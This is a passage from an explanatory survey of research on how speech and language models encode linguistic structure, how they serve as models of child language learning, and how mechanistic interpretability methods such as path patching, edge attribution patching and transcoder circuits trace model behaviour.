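In Mandarin, the syllable *ma* has different meanings depending on its pitch pattern, or tone. In *Encoding of lexical tone in self-supervised models of spoken language*, Shen, Watkins and colleagues (2024) trained probes to identify the four main tones, using different syllables for training and testing so that they could not memorise which tone went with which syllable. The probes identified tones better from speech models than from direct measurements of pitch, even when the models were trained only on English or French. Fine-tuning for speech recognition made tone easier to detect in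 the Mandarin model and harder in the English one, probably because tone helps to choose the right Chinese character but not the right English spelling.

The English model had the largest disadvantage in distinguishing the first tone from the fourth and the second from the third, pairs that non-native listeners also tend to confuse. But the probes had learned from labelled Mandarin examples, so their success shows that the English model preserves differences in pitch, not that it sorts them into Mandarin tones by itself.

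Shen and colleagues tested English and Mandarin models every 5,000 training steps and found that accuracy on tones and consonants changed in much the same way. The models therefore did not seem to learn in the same order as children, who are sensitive to tones before consonants.

In a more detailed study, *Tracking the emergence of linguistic structure in self-supervised models learning from speech*, de Heer Kloots, Bentum and colleagues (2026) trained six models on the same 831 hours of Dutch and measured nine kinds of structure as the models learned. In Wav2Vec2, information about acoustics levelled off within about 10,000 steps. Scores for speech sounds, syllables and words came next, and syntax came last. Wav2Vec2 outscored a model trained on non-speech sounds only after about 25,000 steps for parts of speech, and after about 50,000 for grammatical relations between words.

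The model appeared to learn sounds first, then words and finally grammar, though information about word meaning sometimes developed before information about word form. The order also depended on the training task. HuBERT, a similar model, is trained in two rounds. The first model predicts categories based on acoustics, then a new model predicts categories based on the first model's hidden states. The second model learned the different kinds of structure more nearly in parallel. Because the order varies in this way, it is weak evidence about the order in which children must learn.

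These studies suggest that models trained only on sound can respond to some ambiguous sounds as people do, without being given phonetic categories. It is still unclear whether the models use the same mechanism as people or learn language in the same way. The late appearance of syntax, for example, could mean that a model must learn to recognise words first, or only that it takes longer to combine information over long stretches of sound. De Heer Kloots and colleagues suggest testing this by suppressing information about word forms throughout training and checking whether syntax still emerges.

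## Language models as models of human language learners, 2021 to 2026

The late appearance of syntax in speech models bears on an older dispute about how children learn grammar. The sentences a child hears are compatible with infinitely many grammars, yet children reliably arrive at the same complex rules within a few years. Noam Chomsky concluded that children must have innate, language-specific constraints on the grammars they consider. Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon (2026), in *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax learning*, describe this "poverty of the stimulus" argument as one of the most debated ideas in linguistics and cognitive science.

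Neural language models offer a way to test whether the rules of language are innate. They seem to have no built-in constraints specific to language, so if one learns a rule from text alone, the rule need not be innate. Some researchers go further and treat the model as a theory of how people process language, which requires the model and the person to work in similar ways. In an early comparison of such models with people, a 2011 study by Stefan Frank and Rens Bod found that models with hierarchical sentence structure explained nothing about reading times beyond what purely sequential models did.

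### Structural priming

People tend to reuse the structure of a sentence they have just encountered, which psychologists call structural priming. An English speaker is more likely to say *The guest threw the pot to the lady* after reading *A teacher cooked a chicken for a worker* than after reading *A teacher cooked a worker a chicken*. The first sentence shares no nouns or verbs with the other two, so the effect suggests that people represent structure separately from words.

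In Amsterdam, Sinclair, Jumelet and colleagues (2021), in *Structural Persistence in Language Models*, tested whether transformers show the same effect. They gave a model a first sentence (the prime) and measured the probability of a second (the target):

priming effect = log *P*(target | prime with the same structure) − log *P*(target | prime with the other structure)

Suppose a target has a probability of 3 × 10⁻¹⁸ after the matching prime and 1 × 10⁻¹⁸ after the other prime. The effect is then ln 3, or about 1.1. The target is the same in both cases, so its length and the rarity of its words can't explain the difference.

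The researchers generated about 1.3 million pairs of primes and targets from templates. In the main set, the two sentences in each pair shared no nouns or verbs and were unrelated in meaning. Most models showed some priming, but only the two largest versions of GPT-2 showed it for all four structures tested. In GPT-2 Large, the matching prime made the target more probable for 81.0% of passive sentences, 72.1% of sentences like *threw the lady the pot*, 65.4% of sentences like *threw the pot to the lady* and 60.5% of active sentences.

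Testing both structures in each pair was important. In one small model trained on dialogue, passive primes strongly raised the probability of passive targets, but they also raised the probability of active targets more than active primes did. The model was responding to passives in general rather than to a match in structure between the two sentences.

GPT-2 Large resembled people in several ways. Priming was stronger when the two sentences had words with related meanings, when the prime came immediately before the target, and when several primes came first. When one sentence contained a longer phrase such as *a lady with a red bag*, priming weakened in some cases but stayed positive. This suggests that the model encodes some grouping of words into phrases, not just a fixed sequence of word types.

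Nonsense sentences prime people about as strongly as ordinary sentences do, but in the model, nonsense primes such as *The iron threw the hero to the chocolate* made the priming effect negative for two of the four structures and reduced it for the other two. Repeating function words such as *the* also greatly increased priming in the model, although studies of people suggest that these words don't drive the effect. The model's representation of structure therefore seems to depend more on meaning and on particular words than people's does.

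### Dutch sentences rated by Dutch speakers

Priming experiments cover only a few constructions. BLiMP, an English benchmark from 2020, covers 67 types of minimal pair. *BLiMP-RO* (2026) introduces a Romanian version and lists others for languages including Chinese, Japanese, Russian and Turkish. Suijkerbuijk, Prins and colleagues in Nijmegen and Amsterdam created the Dutch version, *BLiMP-NL* (2025). It has 8,400 pairs of 84 types, and nearly all the types come from a seven-volume description of Dutch syntax. The researchers wrote ten pairs of each type by hand, used ChatGPT to generate 90 more from these, and checked every generated pair.

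In each pair, the word that reveals the error is the same in both sentences, and only the context differs. *Ik bekijk de foto van mezelf* ("I look at the photo of myself") becomes ungrammatical if *Ik bekijk* is replaced with *Wij bekijken* ("We look at"). Because *mezelf* occurs in both versions, its frequency can't give either one an advantage.

Suijkerbuijk and colleagues asked native speakers to rate single sentences from 1 to 7, whereas for English BLiMP people chose the better sentence of each pair. Nobody in the Dutch study saw both members of a pair. Grammatical sentences were rated higher in all 22 groups of constructions, but the average for the ungrammatical ones ranged from about 2 to 6. In one group, with sentences like *Which books did Joris put away without really looking at them?*, people rated the versions with and without *them* almost equally. Models also did badly on this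 group, and the researchers advise leaving it out because the "ungrammatical" version may be acceptable Dutch.

A Dutch GPT-2 with 774 million parameters gave the grammatical sentence the higher probability in 92% of sentence pairs. Models with 7 to 13 billion parameters did no better. A simple model based on sequences of up to five words also did very well on some constructions, so success on those constructions is not evidence that a model has learned abstract grammar.

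Comparing a model with the ratings requires a score for each sentence. Raw probability is unsuitable because it falls with every extra word and every rare word. Suijkerbuijk and colleagues used a measure called SLOR, which corrects for both:

SLOR = [log *P*(sentence, from the model) − log *P*(sentence, from word frequencies alone)] / length

If a ten-token sentence has a log-probability of −40 from the model and −70 from word frequencies, its score is 3. The model's scores correlated with the human ratings overall. Across the 22 groups, the gap between grammatical and ungrammatical sentences in the model's scores correlated at 0.49 with the gap in the ratings. Among ungrammatical sentences alone, scores and ratings correlated only very weakly. Suijkerbuijk and colleagues take this as a sign that the models have not learned the underlying rules in full detail. Noise could also have weakened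 the correlation, because each ungrammatical sentence had only about ten ratings.

*LLM Validation Makes Minimal-Pair Benchmarks Easier for Language Models* (2026) later used the ratings to check one way of building such benchmarks, in which language models screen the pairs for quality. Of the 756 rated pairs, the screening models flagged 50 that the human ratings supported. The tested models' accuracy was 13.4 percentage points lower on these 50 than on the supported pairs that passed the screening. In Dutch, average accuracy differed by only 0.1 points between model screening and human filtering, but relying on models for quality control can remove valid items that models find difficult.

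### Agreement in 101 languages

Writing and rating sentence pairs by hand is impractical for a hundred languages, so Jumelet, Weissweiler and colleagues (2025), in Groningen and Uppsala, automated the process for subject-verb agreement in *MultiBLiMP 1.0*. Their program finds a subject and its verb in sentences that linguists have annotated, then replaces the verb with a form that differs in number, person or gender. It produced 128,321 pairs in 101 languages.

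The replacement doesn't always create an error. In Turkish, both *Oğlanlar yürüyorlar* and *Oğlanlar yürüyor* can mean "the boys are walking", although only the first verb is plural. A model that gave the second sentence a higher probability would wrongly lose a point. The researchers therefore counted how often verbs match their subjects in annotated text. When a plural subject came before the verb, the verb was plural in 98.9% of Dutch cases but only 16.1% of Turkish ones, so they kept the Dutch pairs and left out the Turkish ones. They also kept pairs from languages with too little text to decide, so some of those pairs may be invalid.

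They tested 42 models. Llama 3, with 70 billion parameters, and Gemma 3, with 27 billion, tied for the highest average accuracy at 90.2%. Both reached about 98% on the 10% of languages most common on the web, but only about 80% on the rarest 60%. Larger models did better. The extra training that turns a model into a chat assistant lowered accuracy by about three percentage points.

Small models trained on one language each, with no more than a gigabyte of text, averaged 93.8% on the 70 languages they covered, compared with 93.2% for Gemma and 92.6% for Llama. Learning agreement therefore doesn't require a very large model or text from many languages.

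Language models can do worse on other parts of grammar than on agreement. *BLiMPPI* (2026) tests words like *any*, whose use depends on negation and similar contexts. Six models averaged 87.5% on its 87 Greek pairs, compared with 98.6% on Greek agreement in MultiBLiMP. The gap was larger in Icelandic (66.7% compared with 86.4%), but the Icelandic test had only 47 pairs.

### Training on speech to children

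*BabyBabelLM* (Jumelet, Fourtassi and colleagues, 2025) reports that English speakers acquire their language from fewer than 100 million words, while large models now train on more than ten trillion. A model's success with so much text is little evidence of whether a child could learn the same rules. Researchers have therefore trained small models on amounts and types of language closer to a child's experience.

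Philip Huebner and others found in 2021 that a model trained on 5 million tokens of speech to children had similar grammatical ability to one trained on 30 billion tokens of adult text. This suggested that the way adults talk to children might be particularly good for learning grammar. Padovani, Jumelet and colleagues (2025), in *Child-Directed Language Does Not Consistently Boost Syntax Learning in Language Models*, tested the idea in Groningen. They trained models on transcripts of adults talking to children and on equal amounts of Wikipedia text. The English sets had 4.3 million words, the German 3.8 million and the French 2.3 million.

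The results depended on the benchmark. On one designed for the vocabulary of child-directed speech, a model that predicts the next word was 76% accurate after training on the transcripts and 69% accurate after training on Wikipedia. Part of this advantage came from items about questions, which make up 40% of the English transcripts. On an existing test of agreement, training on Wikipedia gave better results in all three languages.

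These comparisons may partly reflect which words were in each model's training text. Padovani and colleagues therefore built a new agreement test from words that occurred in both kinds of text. One version followed the word frequencies of the transcripts and the other followed those of Wikipedia. Both versions included common and rare words.

| Training text | Source of test words | English | French | German |
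|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speech to children | Speech to children | 63% | 78% | 73% |
| Speech to children | Wikipedia | 63% | 67% | 69% |
| Wikipedia | Speech to children | 72% | 86% | 83% |
| Wikipedia | Wikipedia | 75% | 88% | 82% |

Models trained on Wikipedia did better in every comparison than those trained on the transcripts, even with test words chosen to suit the transcripts. Padovani and colleagues suggest that repetitive text allows a model to memorise more and generalise less. Their evidence for this is weak, since the correlation between accuracy and dependence on word frequency was only −0.34 and not statistically significant. They also mention an earlier Tilburg experiment with recorded speech, by Gelderloos, Chrupała and Alishahi. Speech to children may have helped early in training, but models trained on speech to adults generalised better in the end.

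Such speech may still help children. Part of its value may come from having a conversation partner, feedback and shared surroundings, which the models lacked. Padovani and colleagues point to work by Katrien Beuls and Paul Van Eecke in Belgium on learning through communication in a shared situation. Adding such conditions is not easy, however. Later in 2025, Padovani, Bisazza and researchers in Bielefeld reported in a paper's title that "dialogue is not enough to make a communicative BabyLM".

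### Learning what verbs mean

Child-directed speech might still help with word meaning. In *Is Child-Directed Language Optimized for Word Learning?*, Padovani, Jumelet and colleagues (2026) compared it with adult conversation, Wikipedia, and a mix of mostly books, periodicals and television news. They tested models on pairs such as *You can sit out here by me on the other stool* and the same sentence with *try* in place of *sit*.

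They also trained models on two altered versions of each text. In one, they shuffled the words within every sentence, which destroys most English syntax but keeps the same words together. In the other, they kept the word order but replaced many of the words around the verb with others of the same grammatical type. In child-directed speech, shuffling reduced accuracy more than replacement did. This agrees with the theory that learners use sentence structure to work out what verbs mean. The comparison is uneven, though, because replacement changed only 10.3% of the words in the child-directed speech.

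Shuffling did less harm to models trained on speech, whether to children or between adults, than to those trained on written text. Padovani and colleagues conclude that the advantage earlier researchers found in child-directed speech may be shared by spoken language in general. Sentence length could explain some of the difference, because shuffling a short sentence moves words less far. The average sentence had 4.6 words in speech to children, 9.3 in adult conversation and more than 20 in the written texts.

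The models also learned verb meanings before they handled agreement reliably, most clearly with child-directed speech. The Groningen researchers have since contributed to *CAIT* (2026), a toolkit for analysing the syntax of conversations between children and adults.

### A child's worth of text in 45 languages

To extend this work beyond English, Jumelet, Fourtassi and colleagues assembled BabyBabelLM, a collection of training text in 45 languages. Nine languages have the equivalent of 100 million English words, 15 have 10 million and 21 have 1 million. The collection includes speech to children, schoolbooks, stories and subtitles. It leaves out child-style text generated by language models because such text is less varied than real language. *Synthetic Child-Adult Interactions Are Not Developmentally Plausible* (2026) appears from its title to support that decision.

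The researchers trained a separate model with only 17.1 million parameters on each language. On MultiBLiMP, accuracy was 94.1% for French, one of the nine languages with the most training data, and 59.0% for Czech, one of the 21 with the least. Most of the models stayed near chance on tests of reading comprehension and reasoning. A small network can therefore learn agreement from roughly as many words as a person encounters, but it learns much less about meaning.

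The quantity of text is more realistic than its content. For many languages, the researchers had to fill gaps with film subtitles or Wikipedia, and they call the collection "only a gross approximation" of what a native speaker experiences. Bazin and colleagues note that the Dutch set contains very little transcribed speech. They also object that many of these models process their training text repeatedly, up to ten times in recent studies, while a child hears each sentence once. After reviewing nine studies and competitions, they conclude that models trained on realistic amounts of text generally score below humans on grammar tests, and that making the text more child-like has mixed effects.

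### Matching behaviour and matching mechanism

At Radboud University in Nijmegen, Iris van Rooij and Olivia Guest reject the idea that language models can serve as theories of the human mind. Their central objection is that a model which behaves as people do need not work as the mind does, because a different mechanism can produce the same behaviour. They call the mistake of assuming that it must the "success-to-truth inference", a term from Guest and Andrea Martin's 2023 work.

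In the Amsterdam arithmetic experiment, it was impossible to tell from a perfect score which of the two strategies a network used. More accurate predictions don't solve this problem. In a comparison reported by Radboud University, the researchers point out that tide tables predicted high and low water long before anyone understood what caused the tides. Van Rooij and Guest also warn that "tasks are not capacities". On this view, choosing the right sentence in 92% of pairs is success at a task and should not be equated with the human capacity for grammar.

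In *Reclaiming AI as a theoretical tool for cognitive science* (2024), van Rooij, Guest and four colleagues present a proof that creating a system with human-like or human-level cognition is computationally intractable, even under highly idealised conditions. This means that the time required grows so fast with the size of the problem that no realistic project could finish. They infer that any system built in the near future can be at most a "decoy", which looks like a mind in some situations but isn't one. They still see a role for computation in psychology, and want researchers to use AI's formal methods, proofs and simulations to develop theories instead of treating a commercial or engineering product as a theory.

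The logical objection is sound, and it applies to the priming and BLiMP-NL results. A correlation of 0.49 with human ratings, or a priming effect in the same direction as people's, does not establish that models and people share a mechanism. The intractability proof is less relevant to these experiments because it concerns human cognition as a whole, and particular cases of an intractable problem can still have efficient solutions. Networks can evidently learn one such case, subject-verb agreement.

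Researchers who use models as existence proofs can accept the logical objection, because their argument doesn't depend on a shared mechanism. If even one learner without innate grammar acquires a rule from the kind of language children hear, then the claim that no such learner is possible is false. Children could still have innate constraints that make learning faster or more reliable.

The French BabyBabelLM model is fairly good evidence of this type for agreement, though its training text and repeated passes are reasons for caution. The English model trained only on speech to children is much weaker evidence, since it scored 63% where chance is 50%. The evidence so far is negative for the rule at the centre of the innateness debate. To turn *The boy who is smiling can run* into a question, a speaker moves *can*, from the main clause, even though *is* comes first. Padovani and colleagues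 cite a 2023 study by Aditya Yedetore and others in which both LSTMs and transformers trained on speech to children relied on word order instead of learning the structural rule. Such failures don't prove that the rule is innate, because another network, or the same one with more varied experience, might succeed.

Other researchers defend the broader use of models as theories. *Naturalistic Computational Cognitive Science* (2025) argues that scientists can now build models that solve the real problems of natural cognition and then work out how the models do it. This answers part of the Nijmegen objection, but only if researchers study the mechanism and test its consequences in people. Lakretz, Hupkes and colleagues had done so in their study of nested sentences, where they used the mechanism of the LSTM's number units to predict where people would make agreement errors. The overall pattern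 of errors was similar, but on the hardest nested sentences the LSTM fell below chance while people stayed above it, so the LSTM's mechanism can't fully explain how people process agreement.

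## Circuits and the meeting with mechanistic interpretability, 2023 to 2026

The researchers who traced verb agreement to a few units of an LSTM in 2019 did not call their work mechanistic interpretability. Chris Olah, then at OpenAI, first used the term publicly in 2020, for research on image classifiers. By 2023 many researchers were using it for similar work on language models, and most of them had little contact with the conferences where the Dutch and Belgian groups published.

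### Two communities

In *Mechanistic?*, Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024) describe how two groups came to study the same models separately. One formed around the conferences of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), where researchers had presented analyses of LSTMs since 2016. They met regularly at BlackboxNLP, and in 2020 ACL's main conference added an interpretability track.

The other group began in computer vision. Researchers there usually explained image classifiers with saliency maps, a form of feature attribution that marks the important pixels, but by 2020 many distrusted these maps. Olah chose the word "mechanistic" to distinguish research on how a network's parts work together from this approach. In 2021 this research moved to language models, mainly at the AI company Anthropic. Many people joined from outside language research, or from outside machine learning altogether,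 because they believed language models posed an existential risk that better understanding could reduce. Until mid-2023 they shared most of their results on forums such as LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum, in chat groups and at invitation-only workshops. Some opposed publication because it might speed up dangerous AI capabilities. Many academics didn't know this research existed.

When the newcomers began publishing at academic conferences, language researchers complained that the newcomers were rediscovering old methods. Yonatan Belinkov of the Technion in Israel wrote in 2023 that one paper had ignored about five years of work, including direct precedents and better baselines. Jacob Andreas joked that it was "that time of the year when we reinvent probing again". A popular guide by Neel Nanda, a leading mechanistic researcher, credited activation patching (replacing part of a network's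 internal state with the state from another input) to a 2022 paper, although two groups had applied it to neural networks in 2020. Saphra and Wiegreffe also cite *Under the Hood*, the 2018 Amsterdam study, as an early attempt to check a probe with an intervention.

Sarah Wiegreffe and Naomi Saphra's history leans towards the older community, to which Wiegreffe had contributed as a co-author of "Attention is not not Explanation", though they discussed their account with Olah and Nanda. They also acknowledge what was new in mechanistic interpretability. For example, earlier researchers had described single attention heads, while Anthropic's work on "induction heads" explained how pairs of heads combine to continue a repeated pattern such as ABABA with another B.

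The organisers of BlackboxNLP 2023 in Singapore, who included Jumelet from Amsterdam and Mohebbi from Tilburg, tried to bring the two sides together by inviting mechanistic researchers to a panel on the divide. Nanda conceded there that the newcomers had started to engage with general machine learning conferences but not with specialised language venues.

Saphra and Wiegreffe argue that the word "mechanistic" had at least four meanings by then. Strictly, it covers only research that finds causal steps inside a network. People also use it for any study of a network's internals, for whatever the newer community produces, or for interpretability as a whole. An intervention on an LSTM's number units meets the strict definition, but a probe alone does not. Grants and student interest gave language researchers good reasons to adopt the label. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka (2025), in *Unboxing the Black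 Box*, say the goal of AI safety unites both communities, but this fits poorly with research on child language or on tools for translators.

### How GPT-2 completes a date

Michael Hanna, at the ILLC in Amsterdam, was among the first in these groups to work with the newer community. He did his first study of this kind in a programme run by Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. Hanna, Liu and Variengien (2023), in *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?*, examined how the smallest GPT-2 continues *The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17*. A sensible answer is any number from 33 to 99. They measured success as

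probability difference = Σ *p*(later years) − Σ *p*(the start year and earlier years)

If the later years have a combined probability of 0.85 and the others 0.05, the difference is 0.80, or 80%. GPT-2 averaged 81.7% over 10,000 sentences with different nouns and dates.

A circuit is a small set of components that is enough to produce such a behaviour. GPT-2 small has 12 layers, each with 12 attention heads and a feed-forward network. Every component adds its output to the hidden state, where all later components can use it, so researchers can draw the model as a graph with components as nodes and the connections between them as edges.

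Hanna and colleagues searched this graph with path patching. They ran the model on the 1732 sentence but replaced the values sent along one path with those from the 1701 sentence. After 1701, even 15 is a valid ending, so if the path matters, the model gives more probability to some years before 32 and the probability difference falls. The other paths keep their original values, so the change shows the effect of that path alone.

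They started at the output and worked backwards. The components with the largest direct effect were the feed-forward networks in layers 8 to 11 (counting from 0) and one attention head in layer 9. A feed-forward network processes each position separately, so something else had to bring the 32 from earlier in the sentence. In a second round of patching, they found six more heads, in layers 5 to 8, that did this.

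The researchers used the logit lens to find out what each component contributed. This method multiplies a component's output by the weights of the output layer to show which words it makes more probable. The attention heads mostly raised the probability of the start year, 32. The feed-forward networks in layers 9 and 10 raised the probability of the years above it, and the one in layer 11 did so for roughly the first 50 years after it. The network in layer 8 worked mainly through the later networks. Patching its indirect paths to the output lowered performance by 39%, compared with 14% for its direct path.

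In the main test, the researchers gave the circuit the real date and everything outside it the 1701 version. The probability difference was 72.7%, which the paper reports as recovering 89.5% of the original behaviour. When they swapped the two inputs, the difference fell to −36.6%. This is strong evidence that the circuit produces most of the model's behaviour on these sentences.

It is less clear how the feed-forward networks compare two numbers. In layer 10, the ten most important neurons together roughly performed the comparison, though no single neuron did. The hidden states also arranged the years in order along a curve, but the model may not depend on this order to compare them, since removing the dimensions that showed it hardly changed performance.

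The circuit also recovered 88.9% of performance on sentences about price ranges. On a rising list of numbers it recovered 67.8%, or 90.3% after the researchers added another feed-forward network and two heads. Given *The war ended in the year 1732 and started in the year 17*, GPT-2 used the same circuit and wrongly predicted years after 1732. The researchers concluded that the mechanism lies somewhere between memorised answers and a general ability to compare numbers.

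### Testing 32,491 connections

GPT-2 small has 32,491 edges, and testing each with its own intervention is slow. Nanda proposed a shortcut called edge attribution patching (EAP). It estimates how much the loss *L*, a measure of how badly the model does the task, would change if an edge from component *u* to component *v* carried the value from the altered sentence:

score = (*z*′ᵤ − *z*ᵤ) · ∇ᵥ*L*

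Here *z*ᵤ is the output of *u* for the original sentence, *z*′ᵤ is its output for the altered one, and ∇ᵥ*L* is the gradient of the loss with respect to the input of *v*. Two forward passes and one backward pass give a score for every edge.

The estimate fails where the gradient is zero. In an invented example, an edge carries a single number *z*, which is 3 for the original sentence and 0 for the altered one, and the loss is *L* = max(0, 2 − *z*). Patching the edge raises the loss from 0 to 2. But the gradient at *z* = 3 is zero, so EAP gives the edge a score of (0 − 3) × 0 = 0.

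*Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024) corrected this with integrated gradients, one of the attribution methods the VU researchers had compared. Its method, EAP-IG, averages the gradient over several blends of the two sentences' word vectors. With five steps in the example, *z* takes the values 0.6, 1.2, 1.8, 2.4 and 3. The gradient is −1 at the first three values and 0 at the last two, so the average is −0.6. This gives a score of (0 − 3) × (−0.6) = 1.8, close to the true change of 2. Mechanistic interpretability had started as an alternative to gradient-based saliency maps, but its researchers were now using the same mathematics to find circuits.

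The researchers compared the circuits on six tasks by their faithfulness, the share of the model's behaviour that survives when everything outside the circuit receives the altered input:

faithfulness = (*m* − *b*′) / (*b* − *b*′)

*m* is the circuit's score on the task, and *b* and *b*′ are the full model's scores on the original and altered sentences. If *m* = 0.6, *b* = 0.8 and *b*′ = −0.2, faithfulness is 0.8 / 1.0 = 80%.

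On subject-verb agreement, with openings such as *The keys on the cabinet*, EAP's circuits were completely unfaithful until they had 1,000 edges. EAP had missed the essential edge from the word vectors to the first feed-forward network and chosen many heads that received no input from the rest of the circuit. EAP-IG avoided both problems. Its circuits were also better at naming a capital's country, by at least 20 percentage points at every circuit size. But when the model had to name the recipient (Mary, in a sentence about Mary and John where John is the giver), both shortcuts levelled off at about 60%, while circuits based on real interventions quickly passed 80%.

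### Similar circuits that behave differently

Until then, researchers had often judged an automatic method by how many components its circuit shared with one that people had found by hand. Hanna and colleagues showed that this can be misleading. EAP's circuits had shared most of their components with manual ones in earlier tests, but they reproduced the model's behaviour poorly on several of the six tasks. Information has to travel from the input to the output, so one missing connection can disable a circuit that is otherwise correct. Missing that connection lowers the count of shared components no more than missing a less important one.

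The same problem affects comparisons between tasks. The circuit for naming a capital's country and the circuit for naming a category (*diamonds, and other* should lead to *gems*) had an overlap of 0.58, measured as the number of shared components divided by the number that appear in either circuit. The category circuit recovered 61% of the model's behaviour on capitals, but the capitals circuit recovered only 20% on categories. No measure of overlap could predict both results, because overlap is the same in either direction. Across all pairs of tasks, overlap and faithfulness correlated strongly, at 0.86. Overlap is informative when it is very high or very low, but of little use when it is moderate.

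A faithful circuit can reproduce the model's answers and still be incomplete, because it may leave out components that normally suppress a behaviour. Hanna and colleagues suspected this of one EAP-IG circuit that did better on categories than the circuits based on real interventions, but they had no good test for completeness.

### Gender bias in ten attention heads

If researchers can locate the parts of a model that produce a behaviour, they may be able to change it without retraining the whole model. Chintam, Beloch and colleagues (2023) tried this at the University of Amsterdam in *Identifying and Adapting Transformer-Components Responsible for Gender Bias*, presented at the same workshop as the panel. They looked for the attention heads that lead GPT-2 small to continue *The nurse said that* with *she* and *The doctor said that* with *he*.

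One method replaced a head's output with its output for *The man said that* and measured the relative change in the ratio *p*(*he*)/*p*(*she*), so a rise from 0.25 to 0.50 counts as an effect of 1. A second method searched for a whole circuit. The third, DiffMask+, adapted the Amsterdam masks from 2020 to learn one set of heads for all the sentences, using outputs from the contrasting sentence as replacements. Each method selected ten heads, and five heads, mostly in the last layers, appeared in every selection. An earlier study with different sentences found important heads in the middle layers, so the location of "gender bias" depends partly on the test sentences.

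Chintam and colleagues then trained only the selected heads on text with equal numbers of masculine and feminine pronouns. The table shows the change in perplexity, which measures how poorly a model predicts ordinary text, and the reduction in stereotyped choices on two tests.

| Parts trained | Rise in perplexity | Less stereotyping: CrowS-Pairs | Less stereotyping: WinoBias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole model | 44.2% | −1.4% | 4.6% |
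| Last four attention layers | 12.6% | −0.2% | 4.2% |
| Ten random heads | 17.0% | −0.2% | 1.9% |
| Ten heads from DiffMask+ | 17.5% | 4.8% | 0.9% |

The selected heads clearly did better than random ones on CrowS-Pairs, which covers many kinds of stereotype, but slightly worse on WinoBias, which tests pronouns and occupations. Chintam and colleagues suggest that the tests measure different forms of bias, which different components may encode. Perplexity rose by 17%, a substantial increase, though they call the damage to general performance minimal. The rise was no smaller for the selected heads than for random ones.

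### Letting the decoder read earlier layers

The logit lens, introduced in a 2020 post by the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist, suits models like GPT-2, but not the encoder of a translation or speech model, which has no output layer of its own. For these encoders, Langedijk, Mohebbi and colleagues (2023) proposed *DecoderLens*, which passes the states from an earlier encoder layer, instead of the last one, to the decoder to generate a full answer. Researchers from Amsterdam, Tilburg and Groningen developed the method, partly with InDeep funding.

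They tested it on a small transformer that had learned to find truth values that satisfy a logical formula. For "either not-*d* or not-*a*, but not both", the decoder made both *a* and *d* false when it used the third layer's states. Each value fits the "not" in front of its variable, but together they break the rule. From the fourth layer on, the answer was correct. On formulas with two such either-or parts, the third layer produced this error in at least one part in 87% of cases. This suggests that the model first processes each variable separately and combines them later.

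For a recording containing the words *gadgets that are not in use*, the decoder of the speech recogniser Whisper produced no text from the first seven layers, *gadgets that are not news* from layer 15, and the correct words from layer 21. The first seven layers may still hold useful information in a form the decoder can't use, because it learned to read the last layer. The decoder can also supply structure itself. In the logic model, it produced variables and truth values in the correct order even from random noise.

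### Fifty training runs

Most circuit studies examine one trained model, but training it again from different random starting values might produce a different circuit. *PolyPythias* (Van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) provides models for testing this. Oskar van der Wal and Zuidema in Amsterdam, with co-authors elsewhere, trained five sizes of Pythia, a set of open language models, nine more times each. With the original runs, this gives ten versions of each size, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. They also released about 7,000 snapshots saved during training.

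The runs were similar in overall accuracy but less so in individual answers. To measure agreement between two runs, the researchers used Cohen's kappa:

*κ* = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

By the end of training, *κ* was about 0.5. If two runs would agree on 25% of the questions by chance, a *κ* of 0.5 means they gave the same answer to 62.5%. Two models with nearly the same score can therefore get different questions right.

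Probes scored with Voita and Titov's description length showed that the models encoded most linguistic information between training steps 1,000 and 10,000 of 143,000, whatever their size or starting values. The models began to learn gender agreement between steps 100 and 1,000 but were still poor at it at step 1,000. At about the same time, they suddenly developed a strong preference for male words, similar to the masculine default of the LSTM that Jumelet and colleagues studied in 2019.

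Two of the 50 runs, both of the largest size, had sudden jumps in training error and lower final accuracy. Their weight statistics departed from the usual pattern well before their scores fell. This is of limited use as an early warning, because predicting a run's final accuracy required at least 120,000 of the 143,000 training steps.

Other researchers had found that several known circuits appear in Pythia models at about steps 1,000 to 5,000, when the models' answers first become better than random. Van der Wal and colleagues did not look for circuits in the new runs. They left open whether the changes they saw in the weights are connected with the formation of circuits, and suggested that finding out may require interventions during training.

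### Circuits made of features

Attention heads and neurons are often poor units for an explanation, because a single neuron can respond to several unrelated concepts. Newer methods first train a second network, such as a transcoder, to imitate one of the model's feed-forward networks using a much longer vector that is mostly zeros:

*z* = *f*(*W*₁*h* + *b*₁)

output ≈ *W*₂*z* + *b*₂

The input *h* is the hidden state, and the function *f* prevents negative values. Each number in *z* is called a feature. Because only a few features are active at a time, each is more likely to correspond to one recognisable concept. Researchers label a feature by reading the texts that activate it most.

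Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025) released *circuit-tracer*, free software that connects such features into circuits. It implements a method from Anthropic, which describes Hanna and Mateusz Piotrowski as participants in its fellowship programme, mentored by two of its researchers. They presented it at BlackboxNLP, so by 2025 the workshop was publishing tools from the community it had invited to the panel in 2023.

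The software holds the attention weights and rescaling steps fixed at their values for one input. This makes the remaining computation between features linear, so the software can calculate the direct effect of one feature on another exactly, while EAP only estimates it. One example is a circuit for *The keys on the cabinet* in Gemma 2, a Google model with about 2 billion parameters. The circuit includes a feature that seems to respond to the end of a plural subject, much as the number units did in the LSTM.

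In another example, the researchers tested the circuit by changing its features. For the prompt *Fact: The capital of the state containing Dallas is*, the features suggested that the model went from Dallas to Texas and then from Texas to Austin. The researchers multiplied the Texas features by −4 and set features for California to ten times their original values. The probability of *Austin* fell from 44% to 9%, and *Sacramento* became the most likely answer, at 30%. This is good evidence that these features can determine which state's capital the model names, but weaker evidence about their normal role, because the changes were far larger than an ordinary sentence would cause.

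Because the attention weights are fixed, the circuit doesn't show why the model attended to *Dallas*. The transcoder's imitation is also imperfect, and the software shows the difference as "error" nodes that nobody can interpret. If much of the effect passes through them, the circuit may miss an important mechanism. Each circuit covers a single input, and people still do most of the labelling and grouping by hand. Neuronpedia, a website where people can trace circuits without writing code, has since announced support for another type of transcoder.

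### Where the method stands

The November 2026 review *Understanding AI from the Inside*, which Saphra co-wrote, suggests that the two communities have moved closer. It treats the older research on language as part of the history of mechanistic interpretability. It follows a 2024 safety review by Leonard Bereska and Efstratios Gavves in Amsterdam.

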